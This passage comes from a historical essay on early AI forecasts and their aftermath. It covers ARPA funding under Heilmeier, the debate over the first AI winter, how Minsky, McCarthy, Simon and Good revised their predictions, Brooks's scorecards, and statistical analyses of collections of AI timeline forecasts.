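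Heilmeier was in effect requiring researchers to make forecasts that covered a few years at a time and that he could check. He also pushed them toward military problems, such as reading Morse code through noise and interpreting sonar. If he had believed that Minsky had promised him a machine of average human intelligence by 1978, he would surely have asked about its progress, and there is no sign that he did.

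Speech recognition was the project that suffered most clearly. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell recalled Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, and speech research in particular. ARPA had started a five-year speech program in 1971 with written targets, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon program, met the targets in 1976, but DARPA did not fund the follow-up that researchers had hoped for. According to Crevier's history, officials expected a machine that could take spoken orders from a pilot. If so, this is good evidence that they hoped for more than the targets researchers had put in writing. But those hopes were for a voice-controlled cockpit rather than human-level AI, and Minsky's laboratory was not the main participant in the program.

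Robotics also lost money, and SRI lost the most because it had committed heavily to the field. Darrach's *Life* article, which centred on SRI's robot Shakey, probably did not cause the cuts, because ARPA had funded the robot for years and its officials already knew what it could do. The shift away from robots may also explain why Winston asked DARPA for databases and "intelligent terminals" in June 1975, months after Heilmeier took over.

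Accounts of Heilmeier differ. Newell remembered him as trying to shrink the field. Skinner presents him as a mediator who worked effectively with AI's leaders to protect research from Pentagon officers who wanted quick applications. Both could be true, since cutting the projects that were hardest to defend is one way to save the rest.

### Whether there was a winter

Contrary to the usual account, the National Research Council concluded that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", though the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Over the same period, the Mansfield Amendment brought a swift decline in some of the military's other support for basic research. If broken promises had been the main cause of the cuts, AI should have fared worse than fields where researchers had made no such promises, but its three biggest centers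 seem to have fared better.

Inflation may help explain why the researchers nevertheless remembered a squeeze. American consumer prices rose by about 47 percent between 1970 and 1976. A laboratory whose budget stayed the same in dollars could buy about a third less in 1976 and would have had to drop projects. The National Research Council gives no year-by-year figures for MIT in the 1970s and does not say whether it adjusted its figures for inflation.

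Haigh thinks the first AI winter never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year during the supposed winter, compared with about 19 percent a year before it. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent in the nine years from 1969. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

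These figures are good evidence of interest in AI, but not of funding. Anyone could join SIGART for a small subscription, and a new member teaching at a college without an AI laboratory did not help MIT pay its researchers. Haigh accepts this, and writes that any slowdown in DARPA funding hit the few elite laboratories hardest, and that their researchers went on to write the memoirs and shape how the field's history is remembered. They also shaped how AI was taught. In slides for a 2023 talk, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

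Garvey begins by warning that insiders have written most of AI's history, but his own evidence for the cuts comes largely from two insiders, Moravec and Edward Feigenbaum. Feigenbaum called the change "the end of Eden and the beginning of the real world". That phrase fits the National Research Council's account at least as well as Garvey's, since the "real world" implies budgets and deadlines but not necessarily a lack of money. Garvey also dates ARPA's cuts to the start of the decade, while Minsky remembered the constraints arriving in the mid-1970s.

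People from MIT describe disappointment with the research more than a collapse in support. Muehlhauser quotes Danny Hillis, who visited the laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found AI in a state of "explosive growth". When Hillis joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger ones. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey and seen SRI's troubles, still dated the field's "boomtimes" from about 1975.

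AI funding in the 1980s is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field could no longer make promises to funders. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The program was meant to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle and a system for managing air battles at sea. Including that program, federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum could no longer sell promises, so he sold the threat that Japan would get there first. Feigenbaum did say that his book on Japan helped to sell the program. But a self-driving vehicle is also a promise, and DARPA accepted it within ten years of supposedly having been duped. By 1984 Drew McDermott was already warning that expectations had risen too high again.

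### Which steps hold

| Step in the usual account | MIT laboratory | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders made bold forecasts | Yes in 1961 and 1967; disputed for *Life* | Yes |
| Forecasts raised funders' expectations | Possible but undocumented | Yes for translation, probably for speech |
| Failed forecasts disappointed funders | No direct evidence; ARPA became stricter before any MIT deadline passed | Yes for translation and in Britain |
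| Disappointed funders cut the money | Stricter conditions and perhaps less buying power, but no collapse | Deep cuts in translation, British AI and some robotics and speech work, while the field grew |

For MIT, the account fails at the link between the forecasts and the funder's decisions. If Minsky had never mentioned a date, Congress would still have passed the Mansfield Amendment, Roberts would still have had a budget to defend, and Heilmeier would still have asked who cared about the research. At most, the forecasts made officials less patient with the laboratory's answers. This is plausible, because the *Life* article appeared just as ARPA was starting to ask harder questions, but nobody has found an ARPA official who complained about the article.

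In AI as a whole, forecasts sometimes raised funders' expectations and caused a backlash, most clearly where somebody had forecast a specific product and the funder was paying for that product. This happened with machine translation. It also happened with speech recognition, although there the researchers met their written targets, and officials were disappointed because they had hoped for something larger. In Britain, forecasts of human-level AI hurt the field by giving Lighthill a reason to judge it by its old promises, though the forecasts he quoted were anonymous.

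## How the leaders later revised or explained their forecasts

Minsky lived for almost half a century after telling students that the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation. He gave many interviews in that time but is not known to have called the forecast wrong. Among the founders of the MIT group, McCarthy came closest to doing so when he remarked in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than expected, but he did not mention a date.

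People who outlive a forecast have other ways of dealing with it:

- They can deny having made it, as Minsky did with the *Life* quotation. The argument then turns on who said what, and nobody has to defend the date.
- They can keep the goal and name a later date, which concedes that the earlier one was wrong.
- They can change the goal, so that an easier achievement counts as success.
- They can replace the date with a range so wide that nobody alive is likely to see it fail.

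Apart from the denial, McCarthy and Minsky mainly relied on a wide range.

### Five to 500 years

The earliest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy's estimate that AI would take "five to 500 years" is a 1977 article. In it, McCarthy said that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and that he wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A 1978 article reported that he gave the same range for a different goal, domestic robots.

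The joke reflected a real change in how the founders explained the distance to human-level AI, from a lack of resources to a need for conceptual breakthroughs. Around 1964 Minsky had written that the field lacked only qualified effort and better machines, and in 1968 Papert had put money and people first. Breakthroughs can't be scheduled the way a government can schedule money and people, so McCarthy had good reason to make his range wide.

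Counting from 1977, the range runs from 1982 to 2477. Its usefulness as a forecast depends on how likely he thought each part of the range was, which he didn't explain. If every year was equally likely, the chance of human-level AI by 2025, a reasonable date for it on a loose definition, was only about 9 percent. If instead each doubling of the wait was equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years had the same chance as 50 to 100, the chance was about 49 percent and the midpoint falls in 2027. The forecast could be considered the best that any of the founders made, or too vague to count as a forecast at all.

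The numbers changed as people repeated them. By 1981 Minsky was quoting McCarthy's estimate as "four to 400 years". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the Einstein remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays to the list. She treats the remark as a sign that McCarthy had resigned himself to giving up his original idea of AI, but in the 1977 version he still thought success might be only five years away.

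### What Minsky remembered about 1970

Minsky told David Stork in the 1990s that Darrach had made up the *Life* quotation. He said he had actually "believed in realism" at the time, and summed up his view with McCarthy's remark that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in four to 400 years.

If that was his view in 1970, Darrach misrepresented him badly. Someone who expected it to take four to 400 years would put the chance of success within eight years at about 15 percent if each doubling of the wait were equally likely, or 1 percent if every year were equally likely, and both figures are too low to justify saying "we will have".

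But the recollection is unproved. The earliest example Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using the formula is from 1981, 11 years after the article and three years after the last date it forecast. The formula may well be older, since a joke can circulate among colleagues for years before a reporter hears it. Muehlhauser allows that both men may have thought this way in 1970, but he had no source to confirm it.

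Minsky's writings from closer to the time are mixed. In 1966 he found it hard to say how close machines were, and in December 1970 he and Papert could not tell ARPA how much a machine would need to know before it could teach itself. Both statements are consistent with a wide range, but the 1967 textbook is not. Someone who expected human-level AI in four to 400 years, with each doubling of the time equally likely, would give it about a 44 percent chance of arriving within a 30-year generation, which is too low to be "convinced" of it. To have held that range in 1970, Minsky would have had to lose his conviction within three years of publishing it.

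McCarthy may have been the more cautious of the two. In September 1976 he sent Minsky comments on a draft paper that included a history of AI, and he doubted its picture of steady progress. He wrote that researchers had solved only miniature versions of their problems and would have to solve them again, which he considered normal for such a difficult science. If Minsky was still describing steady progress in 1976, he may have adopted McCarthy's realism later than he remembered.

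### What Minsky thought was missing

Danny Hillis remembered the mood at the laboratory changing from excitement in 1974 to doubt a few years later, before the forecast period given in *Life* had ended. He was a newcomer in 1974, so his first impression is better evidence of the atmosphere than of what the leaders expected.

Hillis also recalled that when he first went looking for Minsky, he found him in the basement, working every night on a new kind of computer. It was probably the one Minsky had designed for schools, which he and Papert formed a company to sell. This would have been an odd, though possible, way for Minsky to spend his evenings if he expected a machine of average human intelligence by 1978.

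By about 1981 Minsky had come to think that children's abilities were the hard part of AI. He told an interviewer that the expertise needed for calculus was basically easy, and that he was more impressed by programs like Bobrow's STUDENT, which had to combine different kinds of knowledge as a child does. He conceded that PLANNER, the language behind SHRDLU, had made programs so unpredictable that nobody used it any more. The interviewer also learned that the vision project had been much harder than anyone had imagined. The camera tended to focus on shadows instead of objects, and the robot tried to grasp reflections.

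Minsky (1982) wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that people who saw robots in factories and films thought AI had "gone much further than it has". He argued that researchers could hardly expect machines to do wonders before learning how to make them do ordinary, sensible things. His example of what programs lacked was STUDENT. It could work on a problem in which Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, Bill's father will in two years be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. But it did so without any knowledge of what an uncle is. It relied on a couple of hundred tricks, such as detecting that "Bill's father's uncle" resembled "Bill's father" and guessing that "is" usually means "equals".

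In 1967 Minsky listed programs that dealt with ordinary language among the beginnings of a revolution. Fifteen years later he explained how little knowledge the laboratory's best-known example contained. He did not dismiss it, because he suspected that human understanding also consists of tricks, though of a great many that support one another. For example, a person can check whether there are three pens on a table by counting them aloud or by matching them one by one against another set of three, and can switch methods if one fails. Minsky thought that machines would need rich networks of such methods, and that "too few" researchers were working on programs that could learn and reason by analogy. He expected such programs "someday".

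Minsky had therefore stopped using the programs of the 1960s to judge how near the goal was, but he had not lowered the goal to suit them.

### The 1984 panel

By 1984 companies were spending heavily on expert systems, and researchers who remembered the earlier promises were nervous. Drew McDermott, by then at Yale, chaired a discussion of the problem at the field's main American conference, in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's self-driving vehicles failed to roll, Japan's program came to nothing, the startups collapsed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would pay for AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but the market for specialized AI computers did collapse in 1987, and many expert-system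 companies failed.

Roger Schank admitted a failed forecast far more plainly than Minsky ever did. Minsky's former student Eugene Charniak had told Schank that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. About ten years later, Schank told an audience, "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," and added that he might not manage it in fifty. But he had made the promise in conversation, so it was easier to give up than a signed forecast would have been.

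Schank worried mainly that researchers now expected too little. He thought they had begun to confuse useful software with AI and had forgotten that they were "nowhere near the solution". By contrast, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that as recently as five years before, AI people had gone around talking about how they would clone the human mind, which scared him. That would put such talk as late as 1979, although Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. Chandrasekaran gave no names, and people may have spoken more boldly at conferences than they did in print.

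Some accounts of the meeting say Minsky gave a warning alongside Schank, but he does not speak in the transcript. His warning appeared in *Fortune* the same year. According to the article, which Muehlhauser quotes, he and Schank thought that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

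### Whom Minsky blamed

In the early 1980s Minsky mostly blamed the difficulty of the problem. Nobody yet understood how people do ordinary things, and he thought admiration for Einstein and Beethoven had kept people from noticing.

He also blamed the funders, though more for making the laboratory tiresome to run than for holding back AI. Around 1981 the laboratory still received about $2.5 million a year from government agencies. Prices had roughly tripled since 1963, so this bought nearly as much as the million a year that Minsky remembered getting from Licklider. At the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA said that the speech program was a casualty of politics and new priorities, but that most of the agency's other AI work had stayed intact. He had not been there at the time and was relying on colleagues' accounts. Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing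 exaggeration" when money was scarce, but he was explaining the promises rather than the slow progress.

Later, Minsky increasingly blamed his colleagues. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) describes a visit to him in May 1993. Minsky said that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the wish to reduce the mind to a few simple formulas, and kept dividing the field into smaller specialties. He said he could not get them to see that a mind needs many methods because each often fails. He gave the example of a broken television, whose owner checks the plug, perhaps slaps the set, and then looks for a quick and cheap repairman, turning a physical problem into a social one. He also complained of an "investment principle", by which people keep doing what they already do well. He said he did not consider the laboratory he had founded "a serious research institution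 at the moment".

In an earlier version of the profile, Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Horgan wrote that AI "has not fulfilled its early promise" because of physics envy. This would be one of Minsky's closest approaches to an admission if the words were his, but they are Horgan's paraphrase, and in the 2026 version Horgan wrote only that AI had "faltered". According to Horgan, Minsky still thought that people would soon create machines able to surpass them as scientists.

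Minsky gave the harshest version ten years later, in a speech at Boston University. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," he said, according to Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). He accused researchers of giving up on building a fully autonomous thinking machine. He called "stupid little robots" the worst fad, because graduate students were wasting three years soldering them instead of making them smart. Baard, who reported the speech, notes that Minsky had spent much of his career on commonsense reasoning, which relies on everyday assumptions that people take for granted.

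Minsky did not invent his objection to robots to explain away a failure. He had already said around 1981 that in the mid-1960s he advised his friends at SRI against making their first robot, Shakey, mobile, because the extra engineering would distract them. Shakey was the subject of the *Life* article.

Still, blaming colleagues for choosing the wrong problems is a convenient way for Minsky to defend his old forecast. The formula he recalled in the 1990s contains the same excuse, since it applied only if people worked really hard. He was right that the field needed more work on learning. But learning succeeded through neural networks, a method he had once expected never to compete, and on computers far faster than any that existed in 1997. Lenat's team spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge, and that did not produce human-level AI. So a better choice of problems would probably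 not have produced human-level AI on Minsky's timetable.

Rodney Brooks, who directed the laboratory when Minsky gave the 2003 speech, wrote in his 2018 essay on the history of AI that researchers had failed to reach human-level AI because it was "a very hard goal", not because they lacked brilliance or effort. He also wrote that the people who worked on the blocks world had not thought success was just around the corner. That last claim is too generous to the leaders, since Minsky and Papert told ARPA in June 1973 that they had already covered much of the work. Brooks became a graduate student in AI only in 1976, so he was not in the field at the time.

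### How far to trust these memories

Before Horgan's visit, a former associate of Minsky's pleaded with Horgan not to exploit Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks. The associate said Horgan should ask whether Minsky meant a remark and not use it unless Minsky said it three times. If Minsky also talked this way in 1970, he could have said "three to eight years" without meaning it and later sincerely denied that it was his forecast.

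Hindsight makes memories of old forecasts especially unreliable. People tend to feel that whatever happened was bound to happen, and *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on judging AI forecasts, reports that they also tend to remember their own predictions as more accurate than they were. Relying on what they wrote at the time avoids this problem. McCarthy once checked a memory of his own this way. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he said he had supposed that speakers at a 1948 symposium on the brain discussed making computers behave intelligently. Many years later, when he had to give a retrospective lecture for the Kyoto Prize, he looked up the printed proceedings.

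Minsky's recollections need the same check. An account of his career drawn from conversations with him around 1981 dates the laboratory's formal creation to 1968 and his departure as director to 1973, though the better-supported dates are 1970 and 1972. Errors of a year or two hardly matter in a life story, but if Minsky adopted the four-to-400 formula in the late 1970s and later remembered it as his view in 1970, an error of less than ten years made a lesson learned from failure look like foresight.

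Minsky's explanations of what made AI difficult are more reliable than his memory of dates, because he had written similar things at the time. His 1982 essay is largely consistent with what he and Papert told ARPA in 1970 about foxes, crows and small children.

### A later director who keeps score

Brooks directed the laboratory from 1997 to 2003, and then its successor until 2007, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, each with a date. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds comments beside it, marking each prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic once its date arrives.

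In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth review of his predictions, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up "pretty well" but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. One of his best predictions was that researchers would agree on the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit this prediction, though he admitted that he had no idea they would be it.

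Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" will be correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an almost perfect record today without telling anyone anything useful. Brooks took more risk than that, because many of his dates were only a few years away and some predictions also set a latest date. But he gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him, and he scores his predictions himself.

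In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks also scored seven predictions early. One was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. That date was still about 18 months away, so scoring the prediction also meant forecasting its outcome.

Brooks changed a definition at the same time. In 2018 he had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the biggest American cities before 2028, meaning taxis that needed no human help. He now counts services like Waymo's, in which people can step in remotely. This makes his forecast easier to prove wrong, whereas changing the goal usually protects a forecaster. He announced the change and left the old wording in place for comparison.

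Two of Brooks's open predictions are close in subject to Minsky's forecasts. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expects none before 2050 that has "any real idea" of its own existence, or that understands people as a six-year-old does. The second prediction is vague. Someone could already argue that a chatbot understands people as well as a six-year-old, and Brooks could answer that it is not a robot and has no real idea of anything. Readers in 2050 may argue over the wording, as people did over "substantially solved" in 1997.

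## What collections of AI forecasts show

Brooks scores his own predictions, but most people who forecast human-level AI never revisited theirs, so other researchers have collected and compared the forecasts. These collections help show whether Minsky and his colleagues were unusually optimistic, and whether the failure of the early forecasts is a good reason to doubt today's forecasts that human-level AI is near.

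### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder forecasts than Minsky. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh, written with Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan military and business operations. The speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contained the four ten-year predictions that Dreyfus attacked in 1965.

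Their reasoning was much like Minsky's in 1967. Computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which have numerical quantities and a known method, but Simon said that most executive decisions are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, is searching for words. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his list of programs that had made a start on harder problems. One discovered proofs in logic, one learned to tell an O from an A, one designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few", but he still gave ten-year deadlines.

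A computer effectively became world chess champion in 1997, after 40 years, about four times as long as predicted. A program had proved the Robbins conjecture a few months earlier, so the forecast of an important new theorem was late by about the same factor, if that theorem was important enough. The music forecast is hard to score because a judge whom Simon trusted had already called the Illinois compositions aesthetically interesting. The fourth forecast, that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", clearly failed. Conversable Economist quotes the sentence only as far as "qualitative statements", which makes the forecast so broad that it could hardly fail.

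Simon and Newell never disowned their forecasts. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that their claims were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". According to Garvey, they replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments "only a decade off". When a professor asked Simon in 1998 where he had made the chess prediction, Simon emailed him the reference and suggested that he read the entire article (Simon 1998). *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, reports that Simon noted he had been off by a factor of four. Simon's record is better than Minsky's, since he acknowledged both the forecast and the size of his error.

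### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found the original passage and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some problem solving and face-to-face service work.

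Comparative advantage is a weaker idea than it sounds. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or repair two cars in a day, and a person can write ten reports or repair one car. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 50 reports for each car it repairs, while the person gives up only ten. It therefore makes sense to leave the repairs to the person, who has the comparative advantage in them even though the machine does them twice as fast.

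The context softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about machines. He wrote that "technologically" machines would be able to do all the work by 1980, and he does not withdraw that in the passage. Machines still cannot do all the work. His list of the jobs that people would keep was much more accurate, as the lack of a robot that can service an unfamiliar car suggests.

### Good's retreating date

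I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was the most precise forecaster of the group. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. He assumed that somebody would build one within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

Good argued in 1962 that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million or so of them in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building the equivalent of a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

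The range in the *Life* quotation also ends in 1978. When Darrach's article came out, a forecast for that year by a scientist with no post at MIT had been in print for eight years. The forecast shows that a serious scientist could believe in such a date, but it does not make it more likely that Minsky did.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than his best guess eight years earlier. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

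| Forecast | Year made | Latest date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is the world's best chess player | 1957 | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Good: a machine that can take over the hardest scientific problems | 1962 | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky: the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | 1997 | Missed |
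| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 2004 | Has not happened |

Minsky's signed forecast allowed up to 30 years, longer than any of the others except Good's 1970 forecast, which allowed up to 34.

### Tracing the famous forecasts

Muehlhauser did his study because people kept telling Open Philanthropy that AI had a history of hype, so current forecasts were probably too optimistic. He read or skimmed several histories, looked up the original sources of many published predictions, and asked himself what he would have believed at the time.

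He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but later writers often exaggerate it. His two main examples are Simon's sentence of 1960, which people quote without the passage around it, and the *Life* quotation. He also found that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. The collection he used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match estimates of the brain's. Researchers who had learned caution mostly stopped giving dates, so a collection of dates contains little information about their views.

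It is harder to say whether an outsider could have known better. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have shared the optimism if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that nobody can be sure of this, and he was judging with knowledge of how the forecasts turned out.

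Muehlhauser also sorted the collection's 65 forecasts by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for the rest, but the correct number is almost certainly 19, because 29 would bring the total to 75. He also writes that the three named groups account for about 70 percent of the collection, which fits their 46 forecasts out of 65.

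Minsky and Simon's generation made less than a tenth of the forecasts in the collection. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, searched for the forecasts. One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI, and the institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew different people would have found a fairly different set, and he came across several forecasts the contractors had missed.

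### Turning phrases into years

The most cited analysis, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), uses an earlier version of the same collection. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster dated only partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

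Reducing a forecast to a single year works well for Good's "1994 plus or minus ten" but badly for most of the MIT group's phrases. "Three to eight years" from 1970 becomes 1975. "Within a generation" from 1967, if a generation is 30 years, becomes 1997 as an end date or 1982 as the midpoint of a range, and Armstrong had to use his judgment on phrases like that. McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" has a midpoint of 2229, though he thought success might be only five years away.

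Armstrong and Sotala cite the *Life* article in their first paragraph, under Darrach's name, as an example of a prediction that AI was just around the corner. Crediting the prediction to Minsky instead would make it an expert's failure rather than a journalist's. Armstrong and Sotala had only 15 failed predictions, so the choice matters more than it would in a large sample.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' forecasts often differed by 50 years or more and looked no different from those of journalists and other amateurs. They had expected this, because judgment improves with practice on repeated tasks and quick feedback, as in weather forecasting, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also separated problems that yield to steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from problems that need a new idea. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was their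 example of a problem that needs a new idea, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. Minsky had treated AI as a matter of steady work and money around 1964, when he said that only effort and machines were lacking.

### Always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about why the forecasts were poor. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, though Minsky's "within our lifetime" sounds like an example of the law.

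The other theory is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be exciting but after their own careers will have ended. The evidence for this theory was better. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The 15 failed predictions had a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

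A cluster like this is suspicious, but sensible forecasters could also produce one. Suppose someone thinks researchers have a 3 percent chance each year of finding the missing idea. The chance that they will have found it passes 50 percent in the 23rd year. If ten years pass without success and nothing else changes, the same calculation again gives 23 years, so the forecaster could reasonably answer "about 20 years" both times.

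The most common forecast in the collection, that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, may turn out to be roughly right, because most of the forecasts date from after 1990. In 1967 that forecast meant 1983 to 1992, which was too early. In 2005 it meant 2021 to 2030, which includes 2025, the date that fits a loose reading of "human-level AI".

### Why failed forecasts look short

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cleaned up the collection and disputed part of the analysis. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed survey results, duplicates, entries gathered in a biased way and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some missing ones. This left the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted.

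The group also replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates: the date by which each person implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the date until which they implied it was unlikely. A forecast of "within 30 years" gives only the first. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, a few years later than Armstrong's 2030.

AI Impacts' main objection, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, is that short forecasts fail sooner, so they are always overrepresented among failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, a third of forecasters say ten years, a third say 20 and a third say 30. By the end of 2010, three batches of ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of 20-year forecasts and one of 30-year forecasts. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, though only a third of all the forecasts were. If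 failures look just like the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

That undermines their inference, but AI Impacts did not find that recent forecasters were much better. Forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for human-level AI. The exceptions were the six made before 1980, which all predicted waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is 1 in 64. That calculation assumes the six were independent, which is doubtful because Minsky told an audience that Simon shared his view. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were far less optimistic, so the famous early forecasts were probably unrepresentative even then.

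People who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey, although about half of the surveys AI Impacts checked showed no clear difference. After 2000, the median date was 2033 among researchers who describe their work as artificial general intelligence and 2051 among other AI researchers. People who expect quick success are more likely to join artificial general intelligence projects, so the gap may be due more to that than to anything researchers learn from the work.

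### Should today's short forecasts count for less?

Many people argue that because the pioneers were wrong to say human-level AI was near, people who say so now are probably wrong too. The argument holds only if today's forecasters resemble the pioneers, they have similar evidence, and the remembered failures are a fair sample of past forecasts.

The last premise is the weakest. A forecast that is too early is proved wrong when its date passes, but one that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. It had not arrived by 2012, so any failed forecast Armstrong and Sotala found that year had to be too optimistic, however good or bad forecasters are in general.

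The sample of pioneers is also small. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence is. Someone who starts with no opinion about how often a kind of forecast comes true, then sees *n* failures and no successes, should put the chance that the next one comes true at 1 in *n* + 2. After five failures, that chance is 1 in 7, or 14 percent. If the pioneers influenced one another so much that they made only two independent judgments, it is 1 in 4. These figures justify caution about a new forecast of the same kind, but not dismissal.

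Today's forecasters partly resemble the earlier ones. Heads of AI companies have money and reputations at stake, as Minsky had with ARPA, and Conversable Economist suggests that the most imaginative experts may be too excited by their advances to see the difficulties. The same post warns that the optimism of 1957 does not prove that later optimism is unfounded. Forecasts now also come from survey respondents, prediction markets and superforecasters (people with proven records of predicting world events), and many of these forecasts are given as probabilities.

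Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimated dates for artificial general intelligence had moved earlier across surveys, markets and models of computing growth. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Language models drafted the RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and people checked it. The reviewers warn that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's judgment against.

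### Forecasts that were too slow

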